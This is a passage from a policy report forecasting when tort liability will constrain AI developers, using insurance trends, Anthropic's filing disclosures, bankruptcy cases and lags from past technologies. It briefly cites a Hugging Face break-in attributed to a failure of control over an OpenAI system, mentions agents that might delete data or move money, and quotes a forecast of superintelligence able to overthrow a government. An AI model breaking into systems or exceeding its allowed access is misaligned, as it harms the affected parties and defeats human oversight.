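Insurance can make companies more careful if safer ones pay less, which is why Weil and colleagues favour premiums tied to safety standards. Excluding AI from cover is a cruder approach. A hospital that loses its cover may stop using an AI system or insist that the developer pay for any harm. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that customers will stop using AI and wants government help to build an AI insurance market. Making developers pay for harm would push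 them to take more care, because the risk would fall on the company that can change the model.

### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, shows that some of this risk has already reached developers. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. The filing also discloses that insurance did not pay all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

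Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

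Anthropic is unsure how the law will treat its agents, which can work inside a customer's systems for days and might delete data or move money. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company doubts whether courts will enforce the liability caps in its contracts. The company also does not know whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product or a service, or when those actions can legally bind the customer.

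Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly so that shareholders cannot later accuse them of hiding one, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen. The uncapped indemnities and the uninsured part of the settlement are better evidence because they are existing commitments and losses.

### Damages and company size

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate the company would take in $68 billion a year, and a payout of 1% of that would be $680 million. A year earlier its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so 1% of annual revenue at that rate would have been $56 million.

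Revenue growing this fast can make damages immaterial to a company by the time a court awards them. The copyright settlement was about 27% of Anthropic's annualised revenue when the company agreed to it, but would be about 2% of the current figure. If juries awarded $10 million for each wrongful death, six losses in a year would have exceeded 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2025, but it would now take 68. More than twenty injury suits were pending against OpenAI in June 2026. If a company of Anthropic's present size lost that many at $10 million each, the total would still be well below the 1% threshold for a material payout. Punitive damages or a large state penalty could push it above that threshold.

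### The judgment-proof problem

Small developers present the opposite problem, because ordinary awards can exceed everything they own and leave them judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court orders. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) applies Shavell's account of this problem to start-ups that sell automated legal advice. Suppose a start-up has $2 million in assets and its software gives 5,000 users the wrong filing deadline, costing each $2,000. The users lose $10 million, but the company can lose only $2 million, so it has too little reason to check the software.

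Victims of an AI company may face a defendant in bankruptcy. Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a court filing that attributed the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, since the company also had serious trouble earning revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

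In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. That is about five times the $6 million award to K.G.M. in the Los Angeles social media trial. Lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets are paid before victims, who then share what remains with other creditors. If $20 million remained for $200 million of claims, each creditor would receive a tenth of its claim, and a $6 million award would yield $600,000.

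Families can sometimes avoid this problem by also suing a richer company, as Megan Garcia did with Google. State officials can protect future users even when past victims cannot collect. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). But a buyer in bankruptcy can often take the assets free of old claims, so it may keep running the product without being liable for past harm.

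### Why training and release decisions may not change

Parental controls and age checks are cheap compared with delaying a new model. Anthropic earns about $5.7 billion a month. If delaying a release by a month cost it 5% of that, it would lose $285 million, about as much as 28 damages awards of $10 million each. A company sued over teenagers' conversations with its chatbot would therefore change the chatbot rather than delay a release.

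The judgment-proof problem is larger for catastrophic harm. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $100 million, so it would reject a $200 million precaution that removed the risk. Its expected loss may be even lower, because judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone.

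Liability could still affect these decisions in other ways. Plaintiffs in the GPT-4o suits allege that OpenAI released the model too early, and California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models. A court order can bind a company even when damages would be too small to change its conduct.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. The delay would show that liability constrained the company only if expected liability had prompted it. Concern about the model seems at least as likely a cause, given how often the company has warned of catastrophe.

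### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a small injury in a way that could easily have been disastrous, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster.

The amount of punitive damages follows the same logic as raising damages to make up for victims who never sue. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 10% chance of a near miss that injures someone who sues and wins $5 million. With ordinary damages, the developer's expected cost is only $500,000. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost rises by $1 billion, and the developer has a reason to spend up to that much to remove the danger.

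The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of incident Weil has in mind. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the cost of repairing its systems, and under Weil's proposal the court would add damages for the worse attacks that the same failure of control might have caused.

One objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were one in a million, the right award would be $100 million instead of $10 billion, and expert witnesses could honestly disagree by a factor of 100. Another objection is that courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which a careful developer's near miss might not involve.

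The Constitution may be a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the award in the example is 2,000 times the compensation. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) partly supports Weil's position, because the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensation, partly on the ground that the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses.

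A $10 billion award could also bankrupt the developer. Weil and colleagues would require insurance for some uses of AI, and an insurer would need to cover only the near-miss award, not the far larger catastrophe. But several states, including California and New York, forbid insurance for punitive damages, so legislatures would have to change those rules. The threat of such an award could encourage developers to hide near misses, which other developers could learn more from if they were public. And the proposal would not address a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first.

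### The danger of too much liability

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, fears that courts will expand AI liability too far. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he argues that a few judges and scholars built modern product liability in the mid-twentieth century with almost no legislation, and that the same could happen with AI. He blames the resulting expansion of liability for driving vaccine makers out of business, raising the cost of insurance and removing diving boards from public pools.

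Ball's second essay in Hyperdimensional explains how this could reach software. Software makers are nearly immune from liability because of contracts and court rulings rather than a statute, so judges can remove that protection case by case, as the Ninth Circuit did for Snapchat's speed filter. AI Frontiers shares part of the concern, warning that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they did not intend.

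The history of jaw implants supports Ball's claim that lawsuits can deprive people of useful products. But DuPont stopped selling to implant makers because it earned almost nothing from them, whereas AI developers depend on selling AI. They are more likely to refuse risky customers, such as hospitals, than to leave the market. Ball also corrected his first essay to acknowledge that the law on design defects has moved closer to negligence since 1998. That shift weakens his argument, because most alleged defects in AI systems are design defects, and a developer that took reasonable care would have a good chance of winning the case.

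Ball wants to change the law. One proposal would protect developers from lawsuits if they met industry safety standards. Another would let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use, so that a florist might get generous protection from the developer and a hospital much less. A reader objected that a bystander injured by an AI agent has no contract with its developer. Ball's scheme could provide payments to bystanders, but they would have no say in the terms.

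Ball agrees with Weil that ordinary liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. Weil would raise damages, but Ball suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards aimed specifically at catastrophic risks.

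## Forecasting when liability will constrain AI developers

A forecast of when liability will constrain AI developers must use events that people with opposite views of AI could check. The table defines four such events, and the probabilities below are this report's own calculations.

| Event | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld injury judgment | An American appeals court upholds damages against the developer of a general-purpose AI model for a death, physical injury or psychological injury | Settlements; verdicts over driver assistance systems |
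| Material payout for injury | A judgment or settlement over such injuries worth at least 1% of the developer's annual revenue, including one obtained by states | Payouts over copyright or privacy |
| Settled law | Lawyers and insurers in most states can predict how an ordinary chatbot injury claim will end | A single favourable ruling |
| Altered frontier release | A developer delays, withholds or changes one of its most capable models, and a court order, settlement, securities filing or internal document gives liability as a main reason | Changes to an app, such as parental controls; delays without such a document |

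The forecast dates a payout by its agreement or judgment, as the comparison of past technologies mostly did, though payment can come much later. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), authors began to receive money from Anthropic's copyright settlement only in late November 2026, more than a year after the company agreed to it, and have received about $2,200 per work so far.

The fourth event will be undercounted because when a company's lawyers advise it to hold back a model, that advice is confidential and may never become public.

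### Two ways to add the lags

The simplest method adds each earlier technology's full wait, measured from its late deployment date, to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second method treats the 2025 ruling in *Garcia* as AI's threshold ruling and adds to 2025 only the part of each wait that came after the earlier technology's threshold ruling.

| Past case | Payout, counting from 2022 | Payout, counting from 2025 | Settled law, counting from 2022 | Settled law, counting from 2025 |
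|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | None known | None known | 2099 | 2094 |
| Asbestos | 2110 | 2040 | 2107 | 2037 |
| Medical implants | 2038 | No threshold ruling | 2059 | No threshold ruling |
| Data breaches | 2038 | 2029 | After 2045 | After 2036 |
| Social media | 2038 | 2030 | After 2038 | After 2030 |

The first method gives a middle date of 2038 for a material payout, and the second gives 2030. The eight-year gap is mainly because AI had a threshold ruling after three years, while such a ruling took 12 years for data breaches and 11 for social media.

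Counting from 2025 is better justified for payouts because it takes into account what has happened since ChatGPT's release. Adding the full lags assumes that families must still wait years for a ruling they already have. But *Garcia* was one trial judge's decision, and the parties settled before any appeal. If the first appeals ruling for injured users comes in 2028, the second method's payout dates move to 2032, 2033 and 2043.

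Neither method gives a useful date for settled law. Counting from 2025, the only two completed cases give 2037 and 2094.

### What five past cases imply for a sixth

If six runners are equally matched, each has a one in six chance of winning. The same reasoning applies to how long liability law takes to form. If we have no reason to expect it to form faster or slower for AI than for *n* past technologies, the chance that it forms faster for AI than for all of them is 1/(*n* + 1), or one in six for five past technologies.

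The rule is most useful for forecasting when the law will settle. In all five past cases, the law either took more than 16 years from deployment to settle or has gone 16 years without settling. To settle within 16 years, by 2038, AI law would have to be faster than all five, and the chance of that is at most about one in six.

AI's early threshold ruling is some evidence against the assumption that AI is like the past cases. The ruling came after three years for AI, and after 8, 11, 12 and 73 years in the four past cases that needed one. If AI were like those four, it would have had a one in five chance of being the fastest, so the result is only mildly surprising.

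Suppose a forecaster initially thought AI law was equally likely to move at the usual speed or faster. If a faster process would beat all four past cases 80% of the time, and one at the usual speed would do so 20% of the time, the three-year wait should raise the forecaster's probability of a faster process from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If there is only a 60% chance that higher courts will accept *Garcia*'s reasoning, that probability falls to about 68%. A quick start is also weak evidence about the later stages. Cars had the shortest of the four waits for a threshold ruling, but the law then took another 69 years to settle.

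### How censored cases enter

A survival curve shows the share of cases still waiting after a given number of years. It can include censored cases, which count as waiting for as long as anyone has observed them. The example below covers the wait from threshold ruling to material payout. It treats cars as censored because no carmaker is known to have made a material payout in the 110 years since *MacPherson*.

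| Years after the threshold ruling | Cases still waiting just before | What happened | Share with no payout afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Data breaches: payout | 75% |
| 5 | 3 | Social media: payout | 50% |
| 15 | 2 | Asbestos: payout | 25% |
| 110 | 1 | Cars: still none known | 25% |

Without cars, the curve would reach zero after 15 years, and a material payout for AI injuries by 2040 would look certain.

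The censored cases barely affect the curve for settled law. Data breach law has been unsettled for 11 years since its threshold ruling and social media law for five, both less than the 12 years asbestos took. Neither is close to settled. In late September 2026, social media companies and teenagers were still arguing over what evidence jurors in the next test trials should hear, including evidence of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

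### The chance of a material payout

The curve describes the four past cases, but AI's wait could be shorter or longer than all four. The past waits divide the timeline into five intervals, and under the small-sample rule, AI's wait is equally likely to fall in any of these intervals. That gives a 20% chance of a payout within four years of the threshold ruling, 40% within five and 60% within fifteen.

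Because *Garcia* may not be the real threshold ruling, the table uses assumed probabilities of 60% that the threshold date is 2025 and 40% that it is 2028. It interpolates linearly between the known waits.

| Payout by the end of | If the threshold is 2025 | If the threshold is 2028 | Weighted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| 2030 | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| 2035 | 50% | 44% | 48% |

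AI differs from the past cases in ways that should change these figures. The adjustments below apply to the chance by the end of 2030, and their sizes are judgements.

| Adjustment | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Starting figure | 28 |
| No payout in the first year after *Garcia* | −2 |
| State suits and ready-made legal arguments | +12 |
| Fast revenue growth | −6 |
| Federal preemption of injury suits | −2 |
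| A major accident | +4 |
| **Adjusted figure** | **34** |

State attorneys general and ready-made legal arguments justify the largest adjustment to the forecast because they make AI more like data breaches and social media than like asbestos or cars. States sued Meta in 2023 and settled about three years later. If the states' suits against OpenAI took as long, they would settle in 2029. Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts that were due to consider many of the same claims in parallel, and California has since sued as well. If each of the ten state suits had an independent 5% chance of a material payout by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. The real chance is lower because the suits share claims, and eight share lawyers, so they may well fail together.

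Private plaintiffs also need little new law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes them applying familiar doctrines, including negligence and strict product liability, to conversations with chatbots. Adam Raine's parents, for example, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

Revenue growth, by contrast, raises the amount a payout must reach to be material. If Anthropic's revenue tripled, that threshold would rise from $680 million to about $2 billion. A settlement equal to the same share of revenue as Meta's guaranteed $12 billion would cost Anthropic about $4 billion today.

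Federal preemption has drawn political attention, but it should change the forecast only slightly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025). But most injury suits rest on general negligence and product liability law rather than AI-specific laws. If Congress has a 7% chance of barring most of these suits by 2030, and doing so would lower the chance of a payout by 30 percentage points, the possibility of preemption lowers the forecast by about two points.

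A major accident would increase the pressure on developers, but payouts might still be slow. The Supreme Court did not rule on punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* spill until 2008, 19 years later. The adjustment assumes a 20% chance of an accident early enough to matter, and that such an accident would raise the chance of a payout by 20 percentage points. Little outside evidence supports the 20% chance of an accident. Manifold's market *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21% in April, but it appears to have had only six traders. It also covers only damage by agents that the victim company had switched on, so the Hugging Face break-in would not qualify.

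The adjusted chance of a material payout by the end of 2030 is therefore about 35%. Similar adjustments, which allow more time for an accident, raise the chance by 2035 from 48% to about 60%.

### The other three events

The social media suits are the closest precedent for estimating when an injury judgment against an AI developer could be upheld on appeal. *California Cases to Watch in 2026* contrasts those suits, which had taken years to approach trial, with the suits against OpenAI, which were "just beginning". Judges coordinated the federal social media suits in October 2022, and the first California jury returned its verdict 41 months later. The federal court was slower, with its first test trial set for June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). A San Francisco judge ordered coordination of the ChatGPT suits in February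 2026. If they also take 41 months to produce a verdict, the first would come in July 2029, and a two-year appeal would end in 2031.

Asbestos litigation moved faster. Clarence Borel sued in 1969, and the appeals court ruled in 1973. At that speed, the Raine suit, filed in August 2025, would produce an appeals decision in 2029. Other suits could also produce one, since five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination include wrongful death claims, according to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

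Settlement is the main obstacle to an appeals court upholding a verdict against an AI developer. A developer that loses at trial can pay the plaintiff to end the case before an appeals court rules, and the defendants in *Garcia* settled without a trial. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some plaintiff wins a verdict early enough, a 75% chance that at least one such case then continues through the appeal, and a 70% chance that an appeals court then upholds one. Multiplying these gives a 42% chance of such a ruling by the end of 2035.

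An appeals court could rule on the central legal questions sooner if a plaintiff lost. Law360 reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn. If the judge dismisses the whole case, the plaintiff can appeal immediately. A reversal would carry more weight than a trial court's ruling that such a suit can proceed, but it would not be a judgment of liability upheld on appeal.

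Under the small-sample rule, the chance that the law is settled by 2038 is at most about one in six. A federal statute could settle the main questions sooner. But many new claims may concern agents by the time courts agree on rules for chatbots, which would keep the law unsettled for longer. The 10% estimate for 2035 assumes that these two effects roughly cancel out.

Liability could visibly alter a frontier release in two main ways. A court order or a settlement with the states could restrict how a developer tests or releases models, as Meta's settlement restricts its apps. Or a developer could change a release and cite liability as the reason, either in a securities filing or in an internal document that plaintiffs find. If the first has a 15% chance by the end of 2030, the second has a 12% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.85 × 0.88), or about 25%.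 With chances of 30% and 20% by 2035, it is 44%.

| Event | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | Main reason for the wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld injury judgment | 15% (5–25%) | 40% (25–60%) | Developers may settle every strong case |
| Material payout for injury | 35% (20–50%) | 60% (45–75%) | States may demand less from AI developers than from Meta |
| Settled law | 3% (1–8%) | 10% (3–25%) | Congress could pass a statute |
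| Altered frontier release | 25% (10–45%) | 45% (25–65%) | The reason may stay secret |

### Existing forecasts

Few people have tried to forecast AI liability. On Manifold, a website where people trade predictions for play money, the market *Will the US establish a clear AI developer liability framework* implied a 39% chance in March 2026 that the US would have a policy by 2028 clarifying developers' liability for concrete harms. Apparently only six people had traded, so one person could move the estimate a long way.

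A probability of about 15% seems more reasonable. The bills are still pending, and Congress has passed liability laws quickly mainly after a disaster or when insurers withdrew. A statute that protected developers from liability if they met safety standards might also satisfy the market's wording, so the market could resolve Yes even if it became no easier for injured people to sue.

The forecasting website Metaculus drew more participants to a question about a different kind of harm. *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2023) asked whether an American court would make a company pay at least $100 million before 2026 for how it used data to train a large AI model. Sixty forecasters put the chance at 10%. When Metaculus ran the question again on 30 October 2025, in *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025), 104 forecasters put it at 15.5%.

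By then Anthropic had already agreed to pay fifteen times that amount. The question should still have resolved No on its wording, because the judge had given only preliminary approval (The Conference Board, *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case*), and final approval came seven months after the deadline. Anthropic was also paying for downloading pirated books, not for training on them.

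The same problem affected a Manifold market with about 55 traders, *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages*. Its creator said the $1.5 billion settlement would count as No because no court had ordered the company to pay damages. By contrast, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 December 2025, will the parties in Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) asked about a settlement and closed on 26 August, the day the deal became public. Someone who followed only questions about court orders would have missed a material payout. Most injury claims also end in settlement, so the payout event above includes settlements.

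Deadlines can mislead in a similar way. In autumn 2025, forecasters gave a 33.3% chance that Meta would settle with the state attorneys general before March 2026, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit* (2025). Meta settled in August 2026, less than six months after the deadline. The forecasters were right to doubt the date, but the answer No doesn't show how close a settlement was.

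Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Both humans and AI systems, however, keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. Forecasting when liability will constrain AI developers requires predicting both AI progress and how long courts will take. The court predictions are probably more reliable, because courts move slowly and their past pace is well recorded.

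### The dates beside forecasts of AI capability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research and development led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August. The San Francisco judge ordered coordination of the ChatGPT suits in February 2026, and by early December the court appeared to have set no trial date.

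Other forecasters differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano sees a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

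After adjustment, the chance of a material injury payout by the end of 2028 is about 10%. If that chance is independent of AI progress, the probability that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 and before any such payout is 18% (0.9 × 0.2) using Erdil's figure and at least 45% using Kokotajlo's. Payouts and AI progress are not fully independent, since faster progress could cause more injuries, but few suits filed in 2027 would finish by 2028.

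Liability would probably have several years to influence developers before full automation if Erdil's median date is right, but probably not if Patel's dates are. A judgment upheld in 2031 might still concern 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in early 2026. The damages would be based on what that obsolete model did, but the ruling could still affect later models if it established a general duty.

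### Whether five hand-picked cases can support a forecast

Five cases chosen because they are well known may be too few and too unrepresentative to support any forecast. We can test this by leaving out one case at a time. The completed waits from threshold ruling to payout are 4 years for data breaches, 5 for social media and 15 for asbestos. The median wait is 4.5 years without asbestos, 9.5 without social media and 10 without data breaches. The median payout date therefore moves between about 2030 and 2035, depending on which case is left out.

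The cases are also less independent than they look, because data breach and social media suits went through many of the same courts in the same years. Counting those two as one case lowers the chance of a payout within five years of the threshold ruling from 40% to about 25%. Adding the makers of insecure software as a fifth case, with no payout expected soon, lowers it from 40% to 33%. Both changes matter, but the doubt about whether *Garcia* was a real threshold ruling affects the forecast more, so the table gives ranges 30 points wide for payouts.

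The objection is stronger for settled law, because only two technologies have gone from a threshold ruling to settled law, and one took almost six times as long as the other. That is too little evidence to estimate a median date for AI. Still, none of the four technologies that needed a threshold ruling had settled law within five years of it, which supports a low probability for AI in the next few years. Someone who expects AI injury law to be settled by 2030 would need a specific reason, such as a statute likely to pass, to think AI will be faster than all four.
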